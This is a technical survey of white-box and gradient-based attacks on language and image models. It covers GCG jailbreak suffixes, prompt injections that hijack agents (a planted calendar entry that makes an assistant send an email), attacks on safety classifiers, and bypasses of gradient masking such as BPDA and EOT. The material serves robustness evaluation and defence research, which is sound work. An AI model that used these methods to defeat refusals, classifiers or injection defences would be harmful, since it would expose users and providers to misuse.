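# The limits of white-box attacks on AI models: internal access, transfer, and multimodal, mixture-of-experts and agentic systems

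## Access levels, attack goals and measures of success

A white-box attack on an AI model uses the model's weights to work out how to change an input so that the model misbehaves. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A black-box attacker works without the weights, sending inputs, looking at the outputs and trying again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in image recognition, white-box algorithms that needed little computation broke defences more reliably than any human could. Against language models, the same approach has been slow, computationally demanding and hard to tune, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. The developers of many of the most widely used models also keep the weights private, so it matters what an attacker can do without them.

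### Tokens, loss and gradient

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it.

An attacker starts by choosing a response they would like to see, often just an opening in which the model agrees to help. The loss measures how far the model is from giving it. For an input x and a chosen response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

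loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

Suppose the chosen opening has three tokens, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, and the loss is about 3.2. The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely. If a change to the prompt raises the first probability to 0.6, the product becomes 0.24 and the loss drops to about 1.4.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each input value. For a picture, it has one rate for each colour value of each pixel, and the sign of the rate shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Anyone who has the weights can compute the whole list in one pass through the model instead of testing changes one at a time. Text is made of discrete tokens with no values in between, so GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known white-box attack on language models, uses the gradient only to choose which tokens of a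 prompt to try replacing.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to get the output they want from a model without changing its weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the older term "adversarial example" more narrowly, as a sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. Adversarial inputs to language models often lack this similarity. GCG, for example, tends to produce strings of gibberish that a human reader would easily notice.

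### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes the input to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is usually the user. Nasr and colleagues add that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm particular people by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending messages in their name.

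*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives a typical case. A user asks an assistant who else is coming to a networking event. The assistant opens the calendar entry for the event, where an attacker has planted text, and sends an email the user never asked for.

Others use the term "prompt injection" more loosely. NIST also includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own text overrides the application developer's instructions. Many jailbreaks fit that description, so keeping "prompt injection" for the third-party case avoids the overlap.

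A jailbreaker sees the whole conversation, but someone who plants text in a web page may not know what the user will ask when the model reads it. Even an attacker who has all the model's weights may not know the prompt their text will appear in. Hofer and colleagues therefore treat knowledge of the task separately from access to the model. One attacker knows the exact task and the files involved, while another has to write a single injection that works across tasks they have never seen.

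### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can see its internal states, and can compute gradients through it. With score access, which they call black-box with logits, the attacker can only query the model, but each answer comes with numbers such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the final output.

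With score access, the attacker loses the gradient that white-box access provides. They can still compute the loss, so they can tell whether a change helped, but only after trying it. With text-only access, they can't compute the loss either, so two refusals look much the same even if one of the attempts nearly succeeded.

Other sources define the access levels differently. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks that use output scores as white-box, while *Fun-tuning* (2025) calls them grey-box. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "grey-box" for everything between that and almost no knowledge. Because the label is a poor guide to what the attacker needed, it is worth checking whether an attack used gradients.

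A separate grey-box case arises when a company trains an open model further on private data (fine-tuning) and sells access to the result. The attacker can get the weights of the original but not of the version on sale. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, study a strict form of this case, in which the attacker knows which open model the company started from and has white-box access to it, but cannot query the target. They built GCG prompts on several open models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts built on a target's own parent worked better than prompts built on unrelated models. A real attacker could often query the product as well, and would be better placed than the one in this experiment.

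| Situation | Access | Can the attacker compute the loss? | And the gradient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloaded open weights | White-box | Yes | Yes |
| Private fine-tune of an open model | Grey-box | On the parent model only | On the parent model only |
| API that returns token probabilities | Score | Yes, where the API returns the tokens that matter | No |
| Chat product with hidden filters | Text-only | No | No |

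Nobody can revoke access to a model's weights once they have been downloaded. With an API, the provider decides what to return. NIST lists limits on returned probabilities among the available defences, but warns that they can interfere with legitimate uses.

Many providers of chat products add a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs, and a stock refusal replaces anything it flags. A user who sees the refusal may be unable to tell whether the model or the classifier produced it. Someone who stole the model's weights would still lack white-box access to the product because they would not have the classifier.

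Researchers often give their test attackers more information than a real attacker would have. For instance, Nasr and colleagues gave their attack feedback from the classifier's confidence score, which ordinary chat users don't see. This follows the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. NIST likewise says white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case.

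### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which it achieves its goal, as judged by a stated rule. The rate depends a good deal on that rule and on what counts as an attempt.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how answers are judged and how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an attacker sends ten harmful requests and gets one answer to each. Seven answers open with a phrase of agreement, so a judge that checks only the opening phrase reports an ASR of 70%. A judge that checks the whole answer rejects three of those seven because they drift off topic or contain nothing useful, and reports 40%. Now suppose the attacker gets five tries per request, and a request counts as a success if any try works. If every request has an independent 40% chance of success on each try, the stricter judge's figure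 rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If instead four of the requests always work and six never do, it stays at 40% however many tries the attacker gets.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on the judge. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same GCG attacks in two ways. One method counted any answer without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, and the other used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The phrase rule gave an ASR of 93.3% on a small Qwen model and 68.7% on a small Llama model, while GPT-4o gave 62.6% and 39.9%. The phrase rule failed completely on GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely uses the listed phrases. GPT-4o gave an ASR of 4.0% on that model.

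Phrase rules are still used because they take almost no compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies one with 30 refusal phrases to about 215,000 responses and uses a language-model judge as a check. Such a rule can count an unusually worded refusal as a successful attack, or a fully compliant answer containing "I cannot" as a failed one.

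Judges that read the whole answer make mistakes too. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used GPT-4-based judges overestimate ASR by 27% on average, going by a manual analysis. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write down how the error enters. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then on average

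measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When real successes are rare, most of the measured rate comes from the second term. With α at 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures will report a rate of nearly 6%, mostly from false positives. Hofer and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-5-mini to score attacks on GPT-5 during the search for better ones. Only 29.4% of the successes it declared were real. They could check because they measured the final ASR from the state of the simulated environment, which showed whether the email had been sent. This kind of check is possible for prompt injections that aim at an action, but mostly not for jailbreaks, which aim at text.

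A comparison that uses one judge throughout can still be unfair, because the judge's errors can differ between models and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may confuse a model into rambling answers that judges mistake for compliance, which would inflate the measured success of attacks like GCG in particular. Studies also differ in what they judge. *JailMeter* (2026) finds that some score toxicity, others harmfulness, and others breaches of OpenAI's usage policy. Studies must also decide how to classify partial successes, which *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts as successes.

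The number of attempts can affect an ASR even more than the choice of judge. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize an earlier comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, which gave GCG an ASR of 0.31 and a rival method 0.89. GCG was scored on one answer per request, while the rival method was scored on the most promising of 392 answers, eight from each of 49 sampling settings. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the two figures measure different things. The same team then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got an ASR of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 0.88, under a different judge. Many of those requests were not harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which also makes the ASR misleading.

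Counting repeated attempts is legitimate if the attacker can make them, for example by continuing to plant emails. The average ASR is more suitable for an attacker with only one chance. Hofer and colleagues report both measures for TAP, a black-box attack in which one language model writes and refines injections against another. The best version of TAP against GPT-5 had an average ASR of 4.7%, but at least one injection succeeded on 30.0% of the test cases over four independent runs of the search.

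ASR also depends on how much effort goes into the attack. For two defences, Nasr and colleagues measured an ASR as low as 1% with a fixed list of old attacks and above 95% with an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the defence it faces.

### Three obstacles

A white-box attack can fail on a system, or be impossible to run, for three reasons, and discussions of AI security often conflate them.

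One reason an attacker may be unable to compute a gradient is that they have no access to the model's internals. The gradient exists, and the company that runs the model could compute it, as could anyone the company gives that access or anyone who steals the weights.

Another is that part of the system has no usable gradient, even for someone who has every weight. A gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes, so it needs a smooth path from the input to the output. A filter that outputs only yes or no interrupts that path, as does a tool that runs a web search. The router that picks which sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model process a token also partly interrupts it.

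The last is a lack of transfer. An attacker without access to the target can build the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, but the attack often fails on the target. Hofer and colleagues had full access to small open models and usable gradients through them, but the GCG injections they optimised on those models succeeded against GPT-5 less than 1% of the time.

The obstacles occur in different combinations, and removing one may leave another in place. An open-weight mixture-of-experts model poses only the gradient problem. A closed model poses the access problem, and an attacker who tries to get around it with a surrogate then faces the transfer problem. If a company gives an outside tester the weights of the model inside its agent, the tester no longer needs a surrogate but still cannot compute a gradient through the agent's web searches.

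## Why a gradient-based attack needs the model's internals

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG as a way to make a model agree to a request it would normally refuse. They left the request as it was and added a suffix, a short run of extra tokens, after it. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the opening that the attacker wants the model to write, the attack looks for the suffix that solves

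minimise over s: −log p(y | x, s)

This is the loss defined earlier, where only the suffix can change. In the opening y, the model agrees to the request and repeats it. Zou and colleagues targeted this opening rather than a complete harmful answer because many different answers would serve the attacker, and a model that has begun to agree usually carries on. Targeting only the word "Sure" was riskier because a suffix that changes the subject would also make that word likely, and the model would then help with something harmless.

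### The chain rule

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Call the embeddings h₀, the output of the first layer h₁, and so on up to hₙ, from which the model computes its token probabilities. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings is a product:

∂loss/∂h₀ = ∂loss/∂hₙ × ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ × … × ∂h₁/∂h₀

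Apart from ∂loss/∂hₙ, each factor is a table of rates for one layer, which lists how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. Take a simple layer that multiplies its input by a grid of weights W and then applies a curve σ to each result, so that hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁). Its table of rates is

∂hₖ/∂hₖ₋₁ = diag(σ′(Wₖhₖ₋₁)) × Wₖ

which is the grid of weights with each row multiplied by the slope of the curve at the point that row reached. To fill in the table, the attacker needs the weights Wₖ and also the activations hₖ₋₁, the numbers that this particular prompt produced inside the model. The layers of a real language model are more complicated, but their rates depend on weights and activations in the same way.

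An API returns text and sometimes token probabilities. From a complete list of probabilities, an attacker could work out how the loss responds to the scores the model computes just before them, but this is one small piece of the product that gives the gradient. The rest depends on the model's weights and intermediate values, which stay on the provider's servers.

Two toy models show why the output can't replace those numbers. The squaring model multiplies its input by 3 and squares the result, while the plain model just multiplies its input by 9. Given an input of 1, both output 9. But the squaring model's output rises at a rate of 3 × (2 × 3) = 18, where the first 3 is the weight and the second is the activation, while the plain model's output rises at a rate of 9. A user who sees only the 9 can't tell which rate applies. They could find out by trying an input of 1.01, which gives about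 9.18 in the squaring model and 9.09 in the plain one. Attackers can estimate gradients from outputs in a similar way, but each change to the input takes at least one query, and every token in a prompt has thousands of embedding values.

Someone with the weights can compute the gradient without the nudges. They run the model forward once, keep the activations, then multiply the factors together from the loss back to the input, which is called a backward pass. *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 published attacks at equal compute, uses the standard approximation that a backward pass takes twice the arithmetic of a forward pass. The whole gradient therefore takes about as much arithmetic as running the model forward three times, however many input values there are.

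### How GCG uses the gradient

The gradient describes what would happen if an embedding moved slightly, but an attacker who types text can only swap one token for another. GCG treats each swap as a step from one embedding to another and uses the gradient to predict its effect. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write out the prediction. If g is the gradient at one position in the suffix,

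predicted change in loss = g · (embedding of the new token − embedding of the current token)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The attacker therefore needs the model's table of embeddings as well as the gradient, and the table is also part of the weights.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the gradient is (0.6, −0.8) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0). The attacker is considering replacing this token with A or B. The true changes in the last column are invented for the example.

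| Candidate | Step from the current token | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, at (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 | −0.3 |
| B, at (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1.2 + 0 = −1.2 | −0.9 |

The gradient ranks A above B, but B lowers the loss three times as much. The prediction comes from extending the slope at the current token in a straight line, and a swap moves far enough for the loss to curve away from that line. Here the loss curves steeply upwards in the direction of the second number, so most of A's predicted gain disappears. An attacker who relied on the gradient would choose A unless they also ran the model on both candidates.

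At each step, GCG runs one backward pass to score every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. It shortlists the best-scoring tokens for each position, randomly samples swaps from the shortlists, and runs a forward pass on each sampled swap to compute its true loss. It then makes the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process from the new suffix.

A suffix with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 single-token swaps. One backward pass ranks them all, while testing them all would take 640,000 forward evaluations per step. Zou and colleagues tested 512 swaps per step, fewer than one in a thousand, but each 500-step search still took 256,000 evaluations. Without a gradient, the attacker would need another way to pick the 512, and a random sample would rarely include the best swaps.

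### Attacks that succeed without a gradient

Computing this gradient requires white-box access, but an attack can succeed without the gradient. Xu and colleagues compared GCG with TAP and PAIR, which use a language model to write the prompts and don't use gradients. On Vicuna 7B, a small open chat model, GCG had an ASR of 98%, and PAIR and TAP each had 94%. On Mistral 7B, GCG and TAP each had 92%, and PAIR had 90%. An answer counted as a success only if it passed a phrase check, a GPT-4 Turbo judge and a human reviewer, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the high figures.

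The gradient mattered much more on Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had hardened through several rounds of attacks by human testers. GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, PAIR on 10% and TAP on 4%.

The gradient also helps a good deal when the target is arbitrary. In one test in *Claudini*, each attack has to make a model output ten random tokens. Averaged over five models, GCG ended with a loss of 4.4, while four gradient-free methods ended between 10.5 and 15.7 with the same compute. The test puts the gradient-free methods at a disadvantage because it removes the prompt templates and judges that some of them rely on for jailbreaks. It measures how well each method searches, which is only part of what makes a jailbreak work.

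Another attack, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), keeps GCG's token-by-token search but takes its candidates from a diffusion model, which generates text by refining a noisy draft. This is meant to produce readable prompts, because guard models easily detect GCG's gibberish. The method still counts as grey-box, so it needs some access to the model, though less than GCG does.

### Why full access can still fail on text

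Images are an easier target because a pixel can change slightly and still leave a valid picture. Suppose an image has 150,000 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and changing any one of them by one level changes the loss by 0.00001 on average. If the attacker shifts every value by two levels in the direction that lowers the loss, the predicted fall is 150,000 × 2 × 0.00001 = 3. That would make a chosen opening about 20 times more likely, and a viewer would probably not notice the change to the image. The prediction is fairly reliable because each value moves only a little. The attacker can then compute a new gradient and repeat the process.

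An attacker writing a 20-token suffix has 20 tokens to choose and can't change any of them gradually. Zou and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens limit how much an attacker can vary the input and make the search computationally hard. They note that some earlier researchers had failed to build reliable text attacks by automatic search, even with access to the weights. But on models that also accept images, attackers had often succeeded by targeting only the first word of the reply.

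Someone who has the weights can avoid the problem by feeding embeddings straight into the model and adjusting them as freely as pixels. But the result usually matches no real tokens, so nobody can type it into a chat box or try it on another model. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) had to replace each optimised embedding with the nearest real token to compare an attack of this kind with text attacks. That replacement is another abrupt change to the input, and it can undo the attack's progress.

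When a text attack fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model has no weakness or the search missed it. The random-token test in *Claudini* helps because a solution is known to exist. The suffix is longer than the target, so it has room for the target and an instruction to repeat it. GCG still ended with an average loss of 7.6 on Qwen 2.5 7B, though success would have meant a loss near zero. Only one attack in the experiments used this shortcut, and it was written by an AI agent running on GPT-5.5.

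Small changes to the search can also greatly affect the result. AutoPrompt, an older attack, uses the same kind of gradient as GCG but chooses the position to change before testing any candidates, while GCG tests swaps at many positions and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of tests per step and measured how often each made a model output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings on Vicuna 7B and 57% on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

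Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, found a similar gap within GCG. They searched for one suffix that would work on many requests, using Llama 2 7B Chat and a test set of 200. A single search of 500 steps gave an ASR of 43.7%. Dividing the same number of steps among ten short searches and continuations of the four most promising raised the ASR to 78.7%. Part of the gain came from how they chose between suffixes. Ordinary GCG uses the average loss, which can keep falling on requests that the suffix already breaks, so they gave extra weight to the requests with the highest losses. Using this score only to decide which searches to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only for the final choice gave 65.2%. The attacker had the same access throughout, so many of the original failures came from the search rather than the model's resistance.

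A search can also reach a low loss without producing a harmful answer, because the loss measures only how likely the opening is. Xu and colleagues describe models that write the opening and then refuse or continue with something harmless. For example, a model may write a function with a dangerous-sounding name and then implement it safely.

Low loss on one request may not mean success on others either. *Claudini* tested this on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Each attack optimised a suffix to get one harmful message classified as safe. *Claudini* then tried the suffix on 40 other messages about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One published method reached a loss of 0.01 on the original message but an ASR of only 30% on the others. An attack designed by an AI agent stopped at a loss of 0.13 and had an ASR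 of 80%. The suffixes with the lowest losses seem to have fitted the original message too closely.

### GCG on larger models

Most of these results come from models with about 7 billion weights. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on open models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion weights. They used harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' AdvBench benchmark and a set of requests for harmful code, and repeated each attack ten times. The figures below are the average ASR in percent.

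| Model | AdvBench, phrase rule | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Code, phrase rule | Code, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not usable | 4.0 | Not usable | 12.3 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that this is because their losses have a more complicated shape, which is harder to search. Three models are not enough to establish this, and these three differ in more than size. They come from different developers, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before answering and has a mixture-of-experts design.

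The search was also small. To keep the computation feasible, Tan and colleagues ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations, about 8% of the number in the original GCG set-up. A longer search might have done better than the 4.0% against GPT-OSS-20B.

*Claudini* gives a reason to doubt that size alone protects a model. Its attacks include prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. These attacks tried to make the model output one chosen word instead of answering the user. The best ones had a success rate of 92% on the version with 8 billion weights and 100% on the version with 70 billion. The search on the larger model got ten times the compute, but each run of that model takes about nine times as much, so the two searches were of similar length. However, forcing one word is easier than getting a long harmful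 answer, and these attacks were newer than plain GCG.

The phrase rule also gave higher figures than GPT-4o on the code requests, by about 27 percentage points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. The rule goes back to early work on GCG. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists nearly 30 phrases for one version of it, including "illegal" and "Hello!".

The phrase rule can also make a new attack look better than it is. Tan and colleagues tested T-GCG, a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the phrase-rule ASR from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the ASR as judged by GPT-4o went from 39.9% to 37.8%, which is within the margin of error. In the random-token test in *Claudini*, T-GCG ended with an average loss of about 10, more than twice that of plain GCG.

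### Later refinements

Researchers have tried to improve both the way the search moves and the loss it follows. Biswas and colleagues changed the way it moves. In their attack, each position in the suffix holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single token, so the gradient can shift all the positions a little at a time. The update, known as exponentiated gradient descent, is

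new probability of token v = old probability × exp(−η × gₖ) ÷ Z

where gₖ is the gradient for that token's probability, η sets the size of the step and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a position is split equally between two tokens with gradients of +1 and −1. With η at 0.5, one update moves the split to about 27% and 73%. The probabilities can never become negative, so the method avoids a correction that an earlier attack of this type needed.

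The model's users can't type a blend of tokens, so after each update the attack takes the most probable token at each position and checks the loss of the resulting text. It also adds a penalty that pushes the probabilities towards a single token. Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic update settles at a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best point. The proof doesn't cover the rounding to tokens or the modified version they used in their experiments. They tested the attack on Llama 2, Falcon, MPT, Mistral and Vicuna, all open models with about 7 billion weights, and report that it was more successful and more efficient than GCG and two other attacks.

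In TAO-Attack, Xu and colleagues changed both how GCG chooses tokens and the loss it uses. GCG's predicted change depends on a step's length as well as its direction. In the toy case above, a third candidate at (−2, 1) would have a predicted change of −2.6 and outrank A, although A lies almost exactly in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. TAO-Attack first keeps the candidates with the best direction, then chooses among them using the predicted change. Its loss also penalises refusals that follow the desired opening, and later penalises harmless continuations.

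The main comparison is with I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG. Both reached an ASR of 100% on three 7-billion-weight models when they started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The differences appeared when both had to start from the same fixed suffix:

| Model | I-GCG: ASR (average steps) | TAO-Attack: ASR (average steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 68% (604) | 92% (305) |
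| Mistral 7B Instruct | 80% (406) | 100% (86) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 100% (66) | 100% (21) |

In a separate test on larger models, TAO-Attack raised the ASR from 73% to 100% on Vicuna 13B but only from 53% to 67% on Llama 2 13B Chat. Each step takes 6.1 to 7.1 seconds, compared with 5.7 for I-GCG, so the saving in time is somewhat smaller than the saving in steps.

It is less clear which of the changes caused the improvement. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the new way of choosing tokens raised the ASR from 55% to 65%. Xu and colleagues then added the refusal penalty and, at the same time, removed a template that made the model's opening admit that the answer was harmful. The ASR rose to 100%, but it fell back to 65% when they put the template back into the finished attack. Much of the second increase may therefore have come from dropping the template.

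Every attack in *Claudini*'s random-token test uses the same plain loss, so the test compares only how the attacks choose tokens. With default settings, TAO-Attack's method ended at an average loss of 3.26 and GCG at 4.43. After an automatic search for better settings, GCG also reached 3.26, while TAO-Attack's method got slightly worse, at 3.46. A new attack can appear to beat GCG simply because nobody tuned GCG.

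In *Claudini*, AI agents also wrote new attacks. The agents could read the code and results of published attacks, and they mostly combined existing ideas and adjusted settings. The best attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned attack from the literature. On Llama 2 7B, however, they did no better than ordinary GCG and worse than tuned GCG, even though the agent had used that model during development. All of these attacks still need gradient access to the model they attack.

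## Systems with parts that have no usable gradient

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of every step, so a single step whose derivatives are all zero makes the product zero, even for an attacker who has every weight. If a step's derivatives are random or undefined, the product is noisy or undefined.

A defence causes gradient masking when it leaves an attacker without useful gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the defence's design makes masking unavoidable. Masking doesn't necessarily make a model harder to fool, because the attacker may have another way to learn which input changes help.

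### Where the gradient breaks down

A step function jumps between fixed values and is flat in between. Rounding, for example, turns both 1.2 and 1.3 into 1, so its gradient there is zero. Some image defences round every colour value to one of a few levels, and converting pictures or sound into discrete tokens has a similar effect.

A zero gradient can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes image classifiers for voting that, after training, often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1. The limited precision of computer arithmetic then made the gradient zero. A different loss function solved the problem.

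When a network makes a hard choice between branches, the gradient does not show what would have happened on the branch not taken. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) studies networks in which on-off units save computation by turning off large parts of the network. The gradient passes through the parts that ran, but it does not show how to switch a unit on or off. Top-k routing in mixture-of-experts models is a hard choice of this kind.

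A system with random steps gives the attacker a different gradient on each run. One defence resizes and pads every image at random before classifying it, so a change that fools the classifier at one size may fail at another.

An external program may have no gradient. Image quilting, for instance, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, and the search for matching patches is ordinary code. Web searches and other tool calls create the same problem for attacks on agents.

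Sometimes the gradient exists but takes too much memory to compute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 defences that use a diffusion model to clean images before classification, and marks nine of them as prone to running out of memory when an attacker computes the gradient.

### Smooth substitutes and averaging

Attackers can get around a component that has no usable gradient with smooth relaxation. They replace the component with a smooth approximation, attack the altered system and try the result on the real one. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this to a defence that compresses images with JPEG, which discards fine detail. They cut the classifier's accuracy from 71% to 0.02% with 400 gradient steps, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255.

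Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced another method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real component on the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute only on the backward pass, so the loss is always that of the real system and only the direction of the next step is approximate. Against some defences, using the substitute on both passes was much less effective or failed completely.

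The simplest substitute, the straight-through estimator, treats the component as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. Bengio and colleagues described it as a way to train networks. It suits components whose output stays close to their input, such as rounding.

Suppose a system rounds a number x to the nearest whole number r, and the loss is (r − 3)². The attacker starts at x = 1.2, which rounds to 1 and gives a loss of 4. The true gradient is

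dloss/dx = dloss/dr × dr/dx = 2(1 − 3) × 0 = 0

so it gives no reason to move x either way. The straight-through estimate replaces the zero slope with 1:

estimated dloss/dx = 2(1 − 3) × 1 = −4

The minus sign means that raising x should lower the loss. If the attacker raises x by 0.1 times the size of the estimate, x becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2 and gives a loss of 1. The estimate is now −2, so each further step adds 0.2. The next four steps leave the loss at 1, but the fifth takes x to 2.6, which rounds to 3 and brings the loss to zero.

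The rounding would stop this attack if x could move by only 0.2 from its starting point. Every value from 1.0 to 1.4 rounds to 1, so the loss would stay at 4 whatever the attacker did. The true gradient at the starting point is zero in both situations, so the attacker can't use it to tell whether an attack is possible.

The quality of the substitute also matters. Wang and colleagues describe BPDA with the straight-through estimate as ineffective against diffusion-based filters, which probably change the image too much for a slope of 1 to be a good approximation. They instead computed gradients through a diffusion filter that needs less compute. The resulting images, with changes of at most 4 levels per colour value, had an average ASR of 80.4% against other filters. The classifier was the same throughout, so the attack had to transfer only between filters.

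For random behaviour, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random change to the input,

gradient of the average loss = average over t of the gradient of loss(t(x))

Averaging 100 independent runs makes the random part of the estimate about ten times smaller, at 100 times the cost of a single run.

Randomness can make a hard choice easier to handle. Suppose a switch turns on with probability p, and the loss is L₁ when it is on and L₀ when it is off. The average loss is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀, which changes smoothly with p even though each outcome is all or nothing. Bengio and colleagues prove that someone training a network can estimate the slope of this average without bias from the outcomes and losses alone, and an attacker can do the same. The straight-through estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

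### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in the original papers.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1, with ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy, while BPDA reduced it to 0% under the same limit. The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA cut this to 30%, worse than adversarial training without the encoding, because the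 model had trained against a weaker attack.

The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack on a larger range of random choices as computationally "impossible". Their strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0%, even when an image counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong all ten times.

BPDA partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model. The attack succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what had been claimed. Those claims were more modest, though, with one of the two defences keeping only about 15% accuracy under attack.

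### What a failed attack proves

People who conclude that a model is robust because a gradient attack failed are relying on an argument like this:

1. The attack found no input within the allowed limits that makes the model misbehave.
2. If such an input existed, the attack would have found it.
3. Therefore no such input exists, and the model is robust.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is often false. That premise requires a gradient that leads towards a successful input, a long enough search and a suitable loss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that masking removes the useful gradient without necessarily removing any successful inputs. The attacker therefore learns only that this particular search failed.

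Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the second premise. They retrained the last layer of a defended image classifier so that every image had a successful adversarial version nearby. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real classifier were weak evidence of robustness.

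This defence adds random noise and combines scores from several layers by sorting them and taking the third highest. Zhang and colleagues replaced this sorting step with a plain average, built attacks on the altered classifier and tested them on the real one. They also averaged over the noise, ran longer searches and changed the loss. These attacks reduced accuracy on a standard set of small images to about 11%, compared with 61.8% under the original evaluation's attack. Their first attempt had exaggerated the damage because a bug allowed changes larger than the limit, so successful attacks need checking too.

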